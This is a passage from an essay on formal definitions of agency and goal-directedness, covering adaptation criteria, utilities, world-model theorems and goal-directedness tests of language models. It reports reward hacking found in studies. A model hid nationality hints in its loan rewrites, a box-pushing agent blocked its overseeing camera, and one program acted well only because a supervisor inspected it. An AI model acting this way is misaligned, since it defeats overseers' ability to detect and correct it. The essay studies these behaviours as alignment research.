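- **Judging loans.** A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten versions. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing similar finances more or less favourably. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.
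- **Pushing boxes.** A program was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

In a neural-network version of the box experiment, the rate of cheating was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures using data released with the original work.

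The results depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each rewritten application on a frozen model's decision after reading it. The hints about nationality came back because the approval depended on what happened later, so training rewarded the system for adapting to later consequences even though it was still myopic.

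Heath replaced exact approval with approval from a program that had learned from examples to judge actions. The best run showed no cheating, but the system did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath's training runs were far shorter than the original ones, so the system may not have learned enough.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it can rule out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but thought that much more capable systems might need it. MONA matters for the adaptation criterion mainly because its designers don't want the system to adapt to later outcomes. The system is still an agent that pursues reward and approval, but a test that included only later outcomes would miss it.

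### Benefits that come through someone else

The formal test also misses the teacher who gives prizes for good homework, even though she isn't myopic. Her prizes directly affect her pupils' utility but not her own, which breaks Assumption 1. Kenton and colleagues concede that in such a case their algorithm finds the other agent, here the pupils, but labels the teacher's decision and utility as chance variables.

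This happens because the algorithm holds all other mechanisms fixed, including the pupils' policy, while it checks for a link to the teacher's policy. Pupils whose policy is fixed work equally hard whatever the teacher does with the prizes, so she has no reason to change what she does, however much she values good homework. But a real teacher would stop giving prizes if her pupils began to find them childish and worked less because of them, so she meets the one-sentence criterion.

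One solution is to add a variable for what the teacher announces on the first day of term. If the pupils' policy is "work hard if there's a prize", the announcement affects their work even while their policy stays fixed, so the test can identify her as an agent. But some agents benefit from their policies without announcing them. The program that learned by evolution strategies gave up a reward of 1 whenever it completed the task in the simulation. It gained from this only because the supervisor inspected its policy before letting it act in reality.

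MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same gap. They prove that it always gives a system a score of zero for a utility that the system's decisions can't affect. They describe pursuing a goal as having a particular effect on the world, a view they note is common but not universal among philosophers.

### Acts valued for their own sake

A person who values an act for itself doesn't fit that view. Suppose a woman sings every morning for the sake of singing, not to entertain anyone or practise for a concert. No change in what her singing leads to would make her stop. The shopkeeper who keeps taking thieves to court is following a plan that no longer serves its purpose, but the singer achieves her purpose every time she sings.

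She could still fit the definition if she sings for pleasure, since pleasure is an effect of singing. An experimenter could make singing unpleasant by giving her a sore throat, and she would probably stop. But if she values the singing itself, its value isn't a further event that the singing causes, so there is no causal link between them for an experimenter to change.

Jørgensen and colleagues can describe her more easily because they treat a utility as a function of the variables in the diagram, including the agent's own action, rather than as a separate variable. In their example, one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, so their utilities are related logically rather than causally.

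The singer therefore meets their basic definition of an agent. So does the rock in the pipe, since anything it does is best under a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This rules out the rock, but also the singer if she would sing under every setting.

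Most acts that people value for their own sake require means, and people adapt those means. Suppose a man values telling the truth for its own sake, and his listeners start to take "yes" to mean "no". If he knows this, he will say "no" when the true answer is yes. The test can identify him as an agent if it uses separate variables for what he says and whether his listeners understand the truth. Similarly, the singer might drink water first if dry air made her lose her voice.

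A clear false negative would require an act so simple that nothing could come between deciding to do it and doing it. Silently reciting a poem for its own sake may come close. Someone who does this every night would still pass the test, but only because of other things she does.

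## Does requiring adaptation toward a fixed utility repair the definition?

In the prisoner's dilemma, natural selection changes a population's behaviour until its members have almost as few offspring as possible. The adaptation criterion still counts this as adapting, because it requires only that a system change its policy, not that the new policy serve any purpose. A natural repair is to require the system to adapt toward the same goal in every altered world.

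Jørgensen and colleagues give a definition that does this. Let c be a setting of every mechanism except the system's own, and let F(c) be the system's policy in that setting. A utility function, U, assigns a number to each combination of values of the object-level variables. The system is an agent for U if

F(c) is a best response for U, for every c

It is a non-trivial agent for U if, in addition,

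F(c) ≠ F(c′), for some pair of settings c and c′

The utility stays fixed while the mechanisms change. For example, moving the cheese changes which way the mouse should go, but not how much it values getting the cheese.

The formal test counts a system as an agent if it adapts to just one suitable change, whereas the fixed-utility definition excludes any system that responds poorly in even one setting.

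### Why the second condition is there

Without the second condition, everything would be an agent for a constant utility, which gives every outcome the same number. Jørgensen and colleagues note that treating something as an agent with such a utility never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real predictions. The second condition excludes the rock in the pipe, which never changes.

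Requiring a fixed utility still doesn't exclude the sea cliff. The cliff's shape changes with the waves, and the cliff is an agent for a constant utility, as everything is, so it meets both conditions. Taken literally, the new definition includes everything that the adaptation criterion does.

Assumption 3 of the formal test would solve this problem. A system that always picked the same one of several equally good policies would never change under a constant utility. But this assumption also excludes rats that keep trying different things when nothing works. A milder rule is that U must rank the system's policy above at least one alternative whenever the alternatives have different effects. A constant utility never does this. The rule doesn't apply when the system's choices have no effect, so a rat can still qualify if it thrashes about after someone disconnects the pedal.

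### Counting the mice

How much this requirement excludes depends on which utilities we allow. If p (the chance that the mouse lands where it aims) is 0.75 or 0.25 and q (the chance that the cheese is on the right) is 0.9 or 0.1, there are four possible worlds. A mouse that makes one move in each world can behave in 2⁴ = 16 ways. In two of these it makes the same move in every world, and the other 14 involve some adaptation.

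Suppose the mouse's utility is a sum of three parts, one for its move, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. Then

advantage of going right = m + c(2p − 1) + k(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Here m is how much the mouse prefers aiming right to aiming left, c is how much it prefers ending up on the right to ending up on the left, and k is how much it prefers getting the cheese to missing it. Any of these can be negative. The original mouse has k = 1 and m = c = 0. The table gives the advantage in each world, then four examples of how a mouse might behave. "Normal" ice usually takes the mouse where it aims, and "reversing" ice usually takes it to the opposite side.

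| | Normal ice, cheese on right | Normal ice, cheese on left | Reversing ice, cheese on right | Reversing ice, cheese on left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of going right | m + 0.5c + 0.4k | m + 0.5c − 0.4k | m − 0.5c − 0.4k | m − 0.5c + 0.4k |
| Wants the cheese | right | left | left | right |
| Wants the right-hand square | right | right | left | left |
| Makes one exception | right | right | left | right |
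| Always aims at the cheese | right | left | right | left |

If only getting the cheese can matter, m and c are zero and the sign of k determines how the mouse behaves. A positive k gives the original mouse and a negative k gives a mouse that avoids cheese, so 2 of the 14 patterns fit.

If the mouse's position can matter too, four patterns fit, even if position and cheese interact, as they would for a mouse that liked the right-hand square only when it found cheese there. Such a mouse can affect what it cares about only through its position, so it has to aim the opposite way when the ice starts to reverse its moves. Its two moves on normal ice can be anything, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 patterns, and they determine its two moves on reversing ice. The two new patterns belong to mice that want the right-hand square or the left-hand square wherever the cheese is. Jørgensen and colleagues usually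 consider utilities that depend on a single variable, and that restriction allows the same four patterns.

If the mouse can also have a preference about the move itself, 12 patterns fit. With m = 1, c = 2 and k = 2.5, for example, the advantages in the four worlds are 3, 1, −1 and 1. This is the mouse in the table that makes one exception. Each of the eight ways to choose the signs of m, c and k produces a mouse that makes a different exception.

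The two remaining patterns belong to a mouse that aims at the cheese on both kinds of ice and a mouse that aims away from it on both. For the first mouse, moving the cheese from left to right must make going right more attractive in both cases. But in the table, moving it adds 0.8k to the advantage on normal ice and subtracts 0.8k on reversing ice, so k would have to be both positive and negative.

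A utility that can depend on all three variables jointly removes this obstacle. For example, it could be 1 if the mouse aimed at the square where the cheese turned out to be, and 0 otherwise. The diagram doesn't include the cheese's location, but it can be inferred from where the mouse ended up and whether it ate. The advantage of going right is then 2q − 1, regardless of the ice. Adding a multiple of this term to the formula gives four adjustable numbers for four worlds, which is enough to produce any pattern, so all 14 fit.

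These counts ignore exact ties and depend on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram recorded where the cheese was instead of whether the mouse got it, a sum of separate utilities would fit only 2 of the 14 patterns. The original mouse's pattern would not be one of them, because its goal would then be a relation between its own position and the cheese's.

The limits on the utility also determine how much we can predict. If we know that a mouse cares only about getting the cheese, or only about avoiding it, we can watch it in one world and predict its moves in the other three. If it might also care about position, we need to watch it in two worlds, with the cheese on a different side in each. If its utility could be anything, watching it in three worlds usually doesn't help us predict its move in the fourth.

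Even a perfect fit doesn't reveal exactly what the mouse wants. A mouse that gains 1 from the cheese and 0.3 from aiming right makes the same moves as the original in all four worlds. To tell them apart, an experimenter could set p to 0.6 and q to 0.1. The original mouse would go left, but the other would go right, since 0.3 is more than the 0.16 it would lose in expected cheese. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a similar result, from research on inferring rewards, that behaviour doesn't generally identify a unique reward.

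### Does any behaviour maximise some utility?

The joint utility that fits every mouse is an example of a wider problem. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising some utility doesn't show that a system has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this point. We can always choose a utility that gives 1 to whatever the system's behaviour causes and 0 to anything else. A robot that just twitches maximises such a utility, although it isn't trying to twitch.

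Shah was criticising coherence arguments, which are supposed to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021) disagrees with him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and describes being goal-directed as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Whether a system fits this description depends almost entirely on which outcomes it is allowed to favour.

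The fixed-utility definition weakens Shah's point because it requires one utility to fit the system's policy in every setting, without referring to the setting directly. The twitching robot's utility has to fit only what the robot actually does.

A joint utility can fit every pattern of choices when there are only four worlds, but not when there are more. If q stays fixed, the advantage of going right is a straight line in p, whatever the utility, because expected utility weights the outcomes by p and 1 − p. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the mouse can switch sides at most once as the ice gets more slippery. If an experimenter tests ten levels of slipperiness, 1,022 patterns of choices involve some adaptation, but only 18 of them fit a utility over the three variables.

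Adding a gauge that records how slippery the ice is would not get around this. The utility could then reward, for each reading, whichever move the mouse makes on ice that slippery, and every pattern would fit again. But the definition covers every setting, including those in which the gauge is broken, and there a mouse with this utility would have to choose its move based on the gauge's reading instead of the actual ice.

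So the definition isn't empty, at least when an experimenter can test many settings. In practice, an experimenter may be able to test only a few settings, while the diagram contains many variables. It then matters a lot which utilities we allow.

One option is to exclude the system's own actions from its utility. Only 4 of the 14 mice then qualify. This is less strict than it seems, because we can treat some reasons for caring about an action as effects of that action. For example, a mouse with a sore left paw might avoid going left, and we can add a variable for the pain this causes. Suppose the pain lowers the mouse's utility by 0.5. It then goes right in all four worlds, since the cheese never makes a difference of more than 0.4. If an experimenter numbs the paw, the mouse follows the cheese again, so it qualifies without any preference about the move itself. A person who values telling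 the truth for its own sake is harder to include, because that value isn't an effect that an experimenter could remove.

Another option is to penalise complicated utilities. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and calculates that twitching is best. In the discussion, Shah objected that many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing goals. This counts against a definition based on what a particular observer finds useful, but less against one based on the shortest program.

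Both options still require a choice about the utility. MacDermott and colleagues, who measure how goal-directed a system is, also have to specify a utility, a class of utilities or a set of variables the utility can depend on.

### What happens to the false positives

If we allow only simple utilities over outcomes, the fixed-utility definition excludes the cliff. Waves carve the cliff regardless of how its shape affects them, so its shape isn't reliably the best one for producing calm water, rough water or any other outcome. A utility that favored whatever shape the waves carved would fit the cliff, but only because it depended on the shape and the waves together.

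Selection fails this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma if the utility is average offspring, because it produces a population of defectors, which has the lowest possible average. The side-blotched lizards may never settle on a mix of colours that we could assess. But selection meets the requirement when each type's fitness stays constant and only one gene matters, so the beetles remain a false positive, provided that birds don't learn to hunt whichever colour is common.

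Some markets also meet this requirement, while others don't. The crop growers meet it in the simple example, because competition always leads them to the largest total gain from trade. The market for peppers and mushrooms doesn't, because no single utility over its total holdings fits its behaviour both when Alice is richer and when Bob is.

Self-adjusting controllers do better under this definition than under the formal test. The controller that calculates its gain minimises the same combination of error and effort in every setting, so it passes both tests. The Nussbaum controller failed the formal test because its rule kept changing when its output had no effect. Suppose its utility is 1 if the error dies away and 0 otherwise. If nothing else disturbs the vat, the controller gets a utility of 1 whether the unit heats or cools. When someone unplugs the unit, every rule gives the same utility,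 so changing the rule no longer counts against the controller. Ashby's homeostat is less certain to pass, because it isn't guaranteed to find a stable setting.

Lookup tables also still meet the definition, since a clockwork mouse with a complete and correct card behaves just like the original. Cards with mistakes are more surprising, because one misprint in the four-entry card always produces a mouse that acts correctly in all but one case. If the utility can depend only on getting the cheese, this mouse isn't an agent. But if the utility can also depend on moves and positions, the mouse is an agent with unusual preferences, and we can no longer say that its card contains a mistake.

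### What happens to the false negatives

This requirement makes it harder for committed, dogmatic and habit-bound agents to qualify. The shopkeeper who takes every thief to court could pass the original formal test because she would hire another lawyer if hers kept losing. Now she has to respond as well as possible to everything that affects convictions, so overlooking one factor disqualifies her. Dogmatic AIXI fails as soon as machine B pays more than machine A, because it keeps playing A. Even a bidder who responds to a new auction rule by cutting their bid from £100 to £80 fails if the best bid is £50.

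The chicks that kept chasing the retreating cup are not agents for eating, since they would have eaten more by walking away from it. They resemble the mouse that always aims at the cheese, so a joint utility could make them agents for walking toward food. But this seems to misdescribe the chicks, which presumably walked toward the food to eat it and were bad at adjusting when this stopped working.

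We could include some of these cases by relaxing the standard of rationality. The wrong move lowers the original mouse's utility by 0.4 in each of the four worlds, so a mouse that makes the wrong move one time in five loses 0.08 on average. If we accept any policy within 0.1 of the best, this mouse qualifies. If we accept any policy within 0.4, every mouse qualifies, including one that always avoids the cheese. So the definition has to limit the tolerance as well as the utility.

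Jørgensen and colleagues' definition allows standards other than best response. They describe one called first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses assuming that others will then adapt to its choice. The teacher who gives prizes for homework isn't making a best response if the prizes cost her anything, but giving them can be rational for a first mover who expects her pupils to work less if she stops. However, to apply this standard we have to say which other things she believes to be agents and what she thinks they want.

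Myopic agents cause no new difficulty, because the definition doesn't require an agent for immediate rewards to be an agent for anything else.

### People whose aims change

The method that Kenton and colleagues propose reliably classifies humans as agents, but it is less clear that people adapt toward a fixed utility.

Suppose a clerk works late because she wants a promotion. Her firm then restricts the promotion to people with degrees, which she lacks, so she stops working late, which is a best response. A year later she has stopped wanting the promotion, and when the firm unexpectedly offers it, she refuses. No fixed utility over her job and her free time fits both her overtime and her refusal. If the promotion is worth the overtime, she should accept it when it requires none. Yet she seems to be an agent throughout.

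We could add the clerk's wish for the job to the diagram as another variable. Jørgensen and colleagues do something like this in their voting simulation, where they include citizens' changing preferences in the model. The clerk's utility could then be a fixed function of whether she wants the job and whether she has it. This works well when we can find out what someone wants without looking at the behaviour we are trying to explain. With hunger, for example, we can check when a person last ate. Otherwise, we could explain any change in behaviour by a change in wishes. A mouse that might want cheese in some worlds and hate it in others could behave in any of the 16 ways.

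People's earlier choices can also affect what they do later. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) formally model people as rationalising their past choices, including those that turned out to be mistakes. The theory predicts that costs people can no longer recover will influence their later choices. For example, a man might go to a concert on a snowy night if he paid £50 for the ticket, but stay at home if a friend gave it to him.

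If his utility adds separate values for money and for how he spends the evening, the £50 lowers the value of both options equally and can't change his choice. A joint utility can fit his behaviour if it makes missing a concert worse when he has paid for it. Whether he adapts toward a fixed utility therefore depends on which utilities are allowed, as did the number of mice that counted as agents. The joint utility need not be an empty description of him, since Eyster and colleagues' theory makes predictions, and the parts of their model can be inferred from choices.

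Agents like the clerk may be common. *Is strong coherence anti natural* suggests that intelligent systems in general make decisions using whatever ways of thinking served them well in the past, and contrasts these "systems with malleable values" with systems that maximise expected utility. If this is right, requiring a fixed utility would exclude many of the most capable agents.

A defender of the requirement might reply that capable agents must have a fixed utility. According to the coherence arguments, an agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. People often cite theorems for this claim, but *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist. Even if they did, they might show that the clerk would do better with stable wishes, but they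 wouldn't show that she isn't an agent without them.

It seems better to relax the requirement that the utility fit in every setting. The clerk could then count as an agent for promotion as long as the post is open to her, just as the clockwork mouse is an agent over the worlds on its card. We would have to choose the range of settings before looking at her behaviour, because any behaviour fits some utility in a single setting. The range would also have to be wide enough to give her some reason to change what she does. The relaxed definition lets people count as agents while their aims last, but it also divides the clerk into one agent that wants the job and a later one that doesn't, which is an odd way to describe someone who has changed her mind.

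## Do other changes to the definition do better?

If an agent must respond optimally to every change, a chick that walks the wrong way is not an agent for eating. If its utility must also stay fixed, a clerk who stops wanting a promotion counts as two agents. Both results look less strange if agency comes in degrees. The chick then adapts badly, and the clerk scores low on what MacDermott and colleagues call coherence, which depends on how similar a system's goals are across decisions.

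### Scoring adaptation

In their post on the causal view of agency, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring adaptation by its speed, its effectiveness (how well the system does as a result), its robustness (adapting to changes in the environment) and its retargetability (adapting to changes in utility). They suggest that regret, the gap between a policy's expected utility and the best available, could help measure effectiveness.

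Regret has different units for different systems, so the table below converts it into a percentage of the possible improvement. A system that doesn't adapt scores 0%, and one that adapts perfectly scores 100%.

| System and change | Result without adapting | Actual result | Best possible result | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum controller, after someone reverses the heating unit (1 if the error dies away) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
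| Bidder who cuts a bid from £100 to £80 under the first-price rule | £0 | £16 | £25 | 64% |
| Dogmatic AIXI, after machine B starts to pay every time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| Shopkeeper, after the cost of a court case rises to £5,000 | −£5,100 | −£5,100 | −£2,000 | 0% |
| Population of cooperators, after defecting becomes profitable (average offspring) | 2.99 | about 1 | 3 | far below zero |

The bidder no longer fails for missing the best bid. The score also reflects that the population of cooperators ends up worse off, which the one-sentence criterion cannot do.

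Dogmatic AIXI and the shopkeeper still do worse than a controller made of three short formulas. Taking robustness into account might rank them more sensibly, since AIXI would adapt to many other changes and the controller to very few. But someone would have to decide how much robustness makes up for a lack of effectiveness. MacDermott and colleagues don't propose any weights, and their example of AlphaGo, which is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options, shows why weights would be hard to choose.

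Scores also don't determine which variables in a causal diagram are decisions, which is what Kenton and colleagues wanted their definition to do. Each variable has to be drawn either as a decision or as something else, so a score of 64% doesn't settle how to draw it.

### Competence across many changes

A system that does well after enough different changes must contain a lot of information about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

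Suppose a mouse steps straight into the left or right square, with no ice. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, but the experimenter announces that, with probability λ, someone will move it to the left before the mouse sets off. The chance that the cheese is on the right is now (1 − λ)q, so the mouse should go right as long as this is above 0.5. It switches sides when λ reaches 4/9. Someone who sees where the mouse switches, but doesn't know q, can work it out:

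q = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.9

The same method can uncover earlier causes. Suppose a lamp influences where people leave the cheese, and q is only 0.2 when the lamp is off. The experimenter can announce that the lamp will stay off, then recover the 0.2 as well by varying the chance that someone moves the cheese to the right.

Richens and Everitt show that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, a policy with no regret under every such change determines the complete causal model of whatever influences the utility. A policy with a little regret determines the model approximately. For example, if the mouse may fall short of the best choice by up to 0.1, it can switch at any λ between 0.39 and 0.5, so the estimate of q can range from 0.82 to 1.

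The theorem has demanding conditions. The changes must include every mixture of interventions on every variable in the environment. The agent must know what has changed and do well without trying things out first. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment, and who can't make random decisions to see what happens. The best policy must also depend on the environment. Finally, the agent's decision must not influence the environment, as is the case when the agent only makes a prediction. This excludes the original mouse, whose choice affects its position. However, Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this last condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

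Trial-and-error controllers don't meet these conditions. After the heating unit was reversed, the error under the Nussbaum controller grew to 6.1 degrees before settling, and advance information about the reversal would have made no difference. The homeostat, MENACE and natural selection also improve only after errors. A definition that required this kind of competence would exclude several false positives, but it would also exclude the rat that found the pedal by jumping and biting.

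Ashby, who built the homeostat, published the good regulator theorem with Roger Conant in 1970. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the proof shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could mean giving the same response to every state.

A complete lookup table does meet the conditions, at least approximately. For the mouse and the moving cheese, a table could have eleven rows, for λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. If the mouse rounds λ down to the nearest row, its regret stays below 0.1. The theorem then implies that the table contains an approximate model, and it does, because anyone can read off roughly where the best move changes. Richens and Everitt say that an agent this capable must have "learned" the model, but a table filled in by coin tosses would have a 1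 in 1,024 chance of keeping regret below 0.1.

### General competence and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The result is closer to retargetability than to robustness, because only the goals change. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules stay the same, that the agent sees the environment's whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other.

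The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a mouse on the icy floor must aim right 20 times. Before starting, it chooses between two goals: landing on the right at most r times, or more than r times. It can't influence the count, so it should choose the more likely goal. If the chance p that it lands where it aims is 0.75, "more than 14" has a 62% chance of success and "more than 15" has a 41% chance. The mouse therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 14 but "at most r" when r is 15, and 15 out of 20 is 0.75, the value of p.

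Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If it can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, an observer can estimate any transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.065 when n is 101, and by at most 0.02 when n is 1,001. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked for agents that broke this condition by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or that act partly at random.

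These results would make a poor definition of an agent, partly because of myopic agents, which have only goals that their next action must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. For example, a mouse picking the better of two moves has to know which is better, but not by how much.

Dogmatic AIXI raises the opposite problem. It is built with a world model, but its regret is 0.8 when it keeps playing the worse slot machine. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

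The results also don't exclude tables, because they show only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one. In this weak sense, the clockwork mouse's card is a model of its nine worlds. Acting for reasons requires a model in a stronger sense, one that the system consults when choosing what to do.

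### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* drops the requirement to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular utility than by guessing at random, and they call this maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads for it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each level of success, they work out the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse. Here the best prediction is that it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability given to its actual moves is

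0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would be perfectly predictable and score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that systems that do worse than chance could get negative scores.

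The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a small grid world with a cliff, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal grew from one square to four, because more policies then did well by luck. When the researchers searched for a utility that fitted the policy, instead of using the true one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy consistently went to the nearest part of the goal, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was only those squares.

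MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages of their measure over the adaptation criterion. The criterion's formal test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms. If a diagram of the same mouse lacks these labels, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds no agent, while the new measure gives the same score as before. The new measure also treats a utility as a hypothesis about the system, so the diagram doesn't have to contain it. It gives a number instead of a yes or no, and researchers can calculate it in practice.

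The main drawback MacDermott and colleagues admit is that the score covers only behaviour under familiar conditions. Suppose the floor becomes so icy that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, but it still aims at the cheese 80% of the time. It now gets the cheese less often than it would by chance, yet its score is still 0.19. A mouse that learned to aim away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. With the minus sign, the first mouse would score −0.19, which would distinguish the two, but only if we tested both on the altered floor. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score under interventions, which would bring back much of the adaptation criterion.

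Without such tests, the measure reduces false negatives but adds false positives. The shopkeeper who takes every thief to court scores highly for pursuing convictions, and the overtrained rats score highly for pressing the lever to get food. But so does a thermostat that always takes whichever of its two actions brings the room closer to the target. Even the rock in the pipe scores 0.69 for blocking water if we describe it as having "chosen" to stay when it could have moved.

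### Preferring simple goals

Orseau and colleagues prefer short descriptions, which helps rule out accidental fits. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method also assumes that an agent sometimes acts at random, so one mistake doesn't rule out a goal.

Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a mouse as pursuing cheese, and one bit per world to list its moves in a table. If each extra bit halves a description's starting probability, the table is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as the goal for nine worlds. With 40 worlds, the goal is about a million times as likely as the table. Someone who watched the real mouse and the clockwork mouse in the same nine worlds would therefore call both devices, and would call the real mouse an agent only after seeing it cope with many more worlds.

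This seems a sensible way to treat tables, but it works less well for controllers. The self-adjusting controller that calculates its gain has a one-line formula, so a device description of it is also short. Simplicity also doesn't fully determine a system's goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't use it to work out what an irrational agent prefers. For example, "wants cheese and chooses well" and "hates cheese and always chooses the worst option" predict the same moves and are nearly equally simple descriptions.

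### Testing language models

Systems can fail to reach a goal because they lack the ability, not because they lack the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including those of Kenton and MacDermott, don't separate the two. They score a system by how fully it uses the abilities it has:

score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

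In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it helped to measure every block several times. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated how tall a tower it should have managed with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers averaged 16.5 cm, it would score 0.75.

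Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but the distinction between ability and effort still applies.

It is not obvious how this definition applies to Hershberger's chicks. They could see the food cup and walk in any direction. If those are the relevant abilities, the chicks should have reached the food, so they score badly. But if learning to walk away from food is a separate ability that they lacked, they may have done as well as they could. A thermostat has no unused abilities, so it gets full marks as long as it does better than chance.

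In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, presented as text. It did about as well after the researchers reflected or rotated a grid or swapped the start and the goal. But when they put a key in a grid with no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 76% without the key.

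Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map of where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could separate a real mouse from a clockwork one, since the card contains no map of where the mouse is. However, none of these changes tests the adaptation criterion directly. Rotating a grid changes the model's input, but "left" still moves it left. Reversing the controls without changing the picture would be a closer match to the icy floor.

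### Adaptation that belongs to the system

The definition could count only what Tom Everitt calls "proper agents", which adapt by themselves. The agency would then belong to the thermostat's designers rather than to the thermostat. The same goes for the clockwork mouse's card and AlphaGo's frozen network. A living mouse or a person would qualify, and so would a language model to the extent that it can learn from its prompt.

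But this restriction does not exclude the Nussbaum controller or the homeostat, which adjust themselves, or natural selection and markets, which adapt without anyone redesigning them. It may therefore work best combined with another restriction. It also requires us to say what belongs to the system. MENACE learned only because an operator moved beads in and out of its boxes, so whether MENACE adapted by itself depends on whether we count the operator as part of it.

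Some biologists and philosophers require an agent to be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed an influential account of this kind in 2009, in which an agent regulates its interactions with its environment in a way that helps it continue to exist. A cell, for example, builds the membrane that separates it from the water around it, and dies if it stops doing so.

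Requiring agents to be individuals that maintain themselves excludes more false positives than any other proposal. The controllers, tables and matchboxes don't maintain themselves. Natural selection isn't an individual, and a market has no clear boundary that it produces and repairs. *Stentor*, the rat and the chicks all qualify as individuals, even if they cope badly when the effects of their actions are reversed.

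López-Díaz and Gershenson think even this isn't enough. They consider both Barandiaran's and Ashby's accounts too permissive, and distinguish four properties that people often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed if it maintains the conditions it needs to survive. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. An open-ended system can also change which futures are possible for it.

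Requiring self-maintenance excludes some systems for reasons unrelated to whether they pursue goals. A program that steers its users' opinions to get more clicks would not count as an agent if engineers kept its servers running, even though it would steer opinions just as well. People also pursue goals that conflict with their survival. A hunger striker can adapt her tactics to the government's response while refusing the food that would keep her alive. The definition still includes her because she is a living individual, but self-maintenance doesn't explain what she is trying to do.

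### Agency relative to a frame

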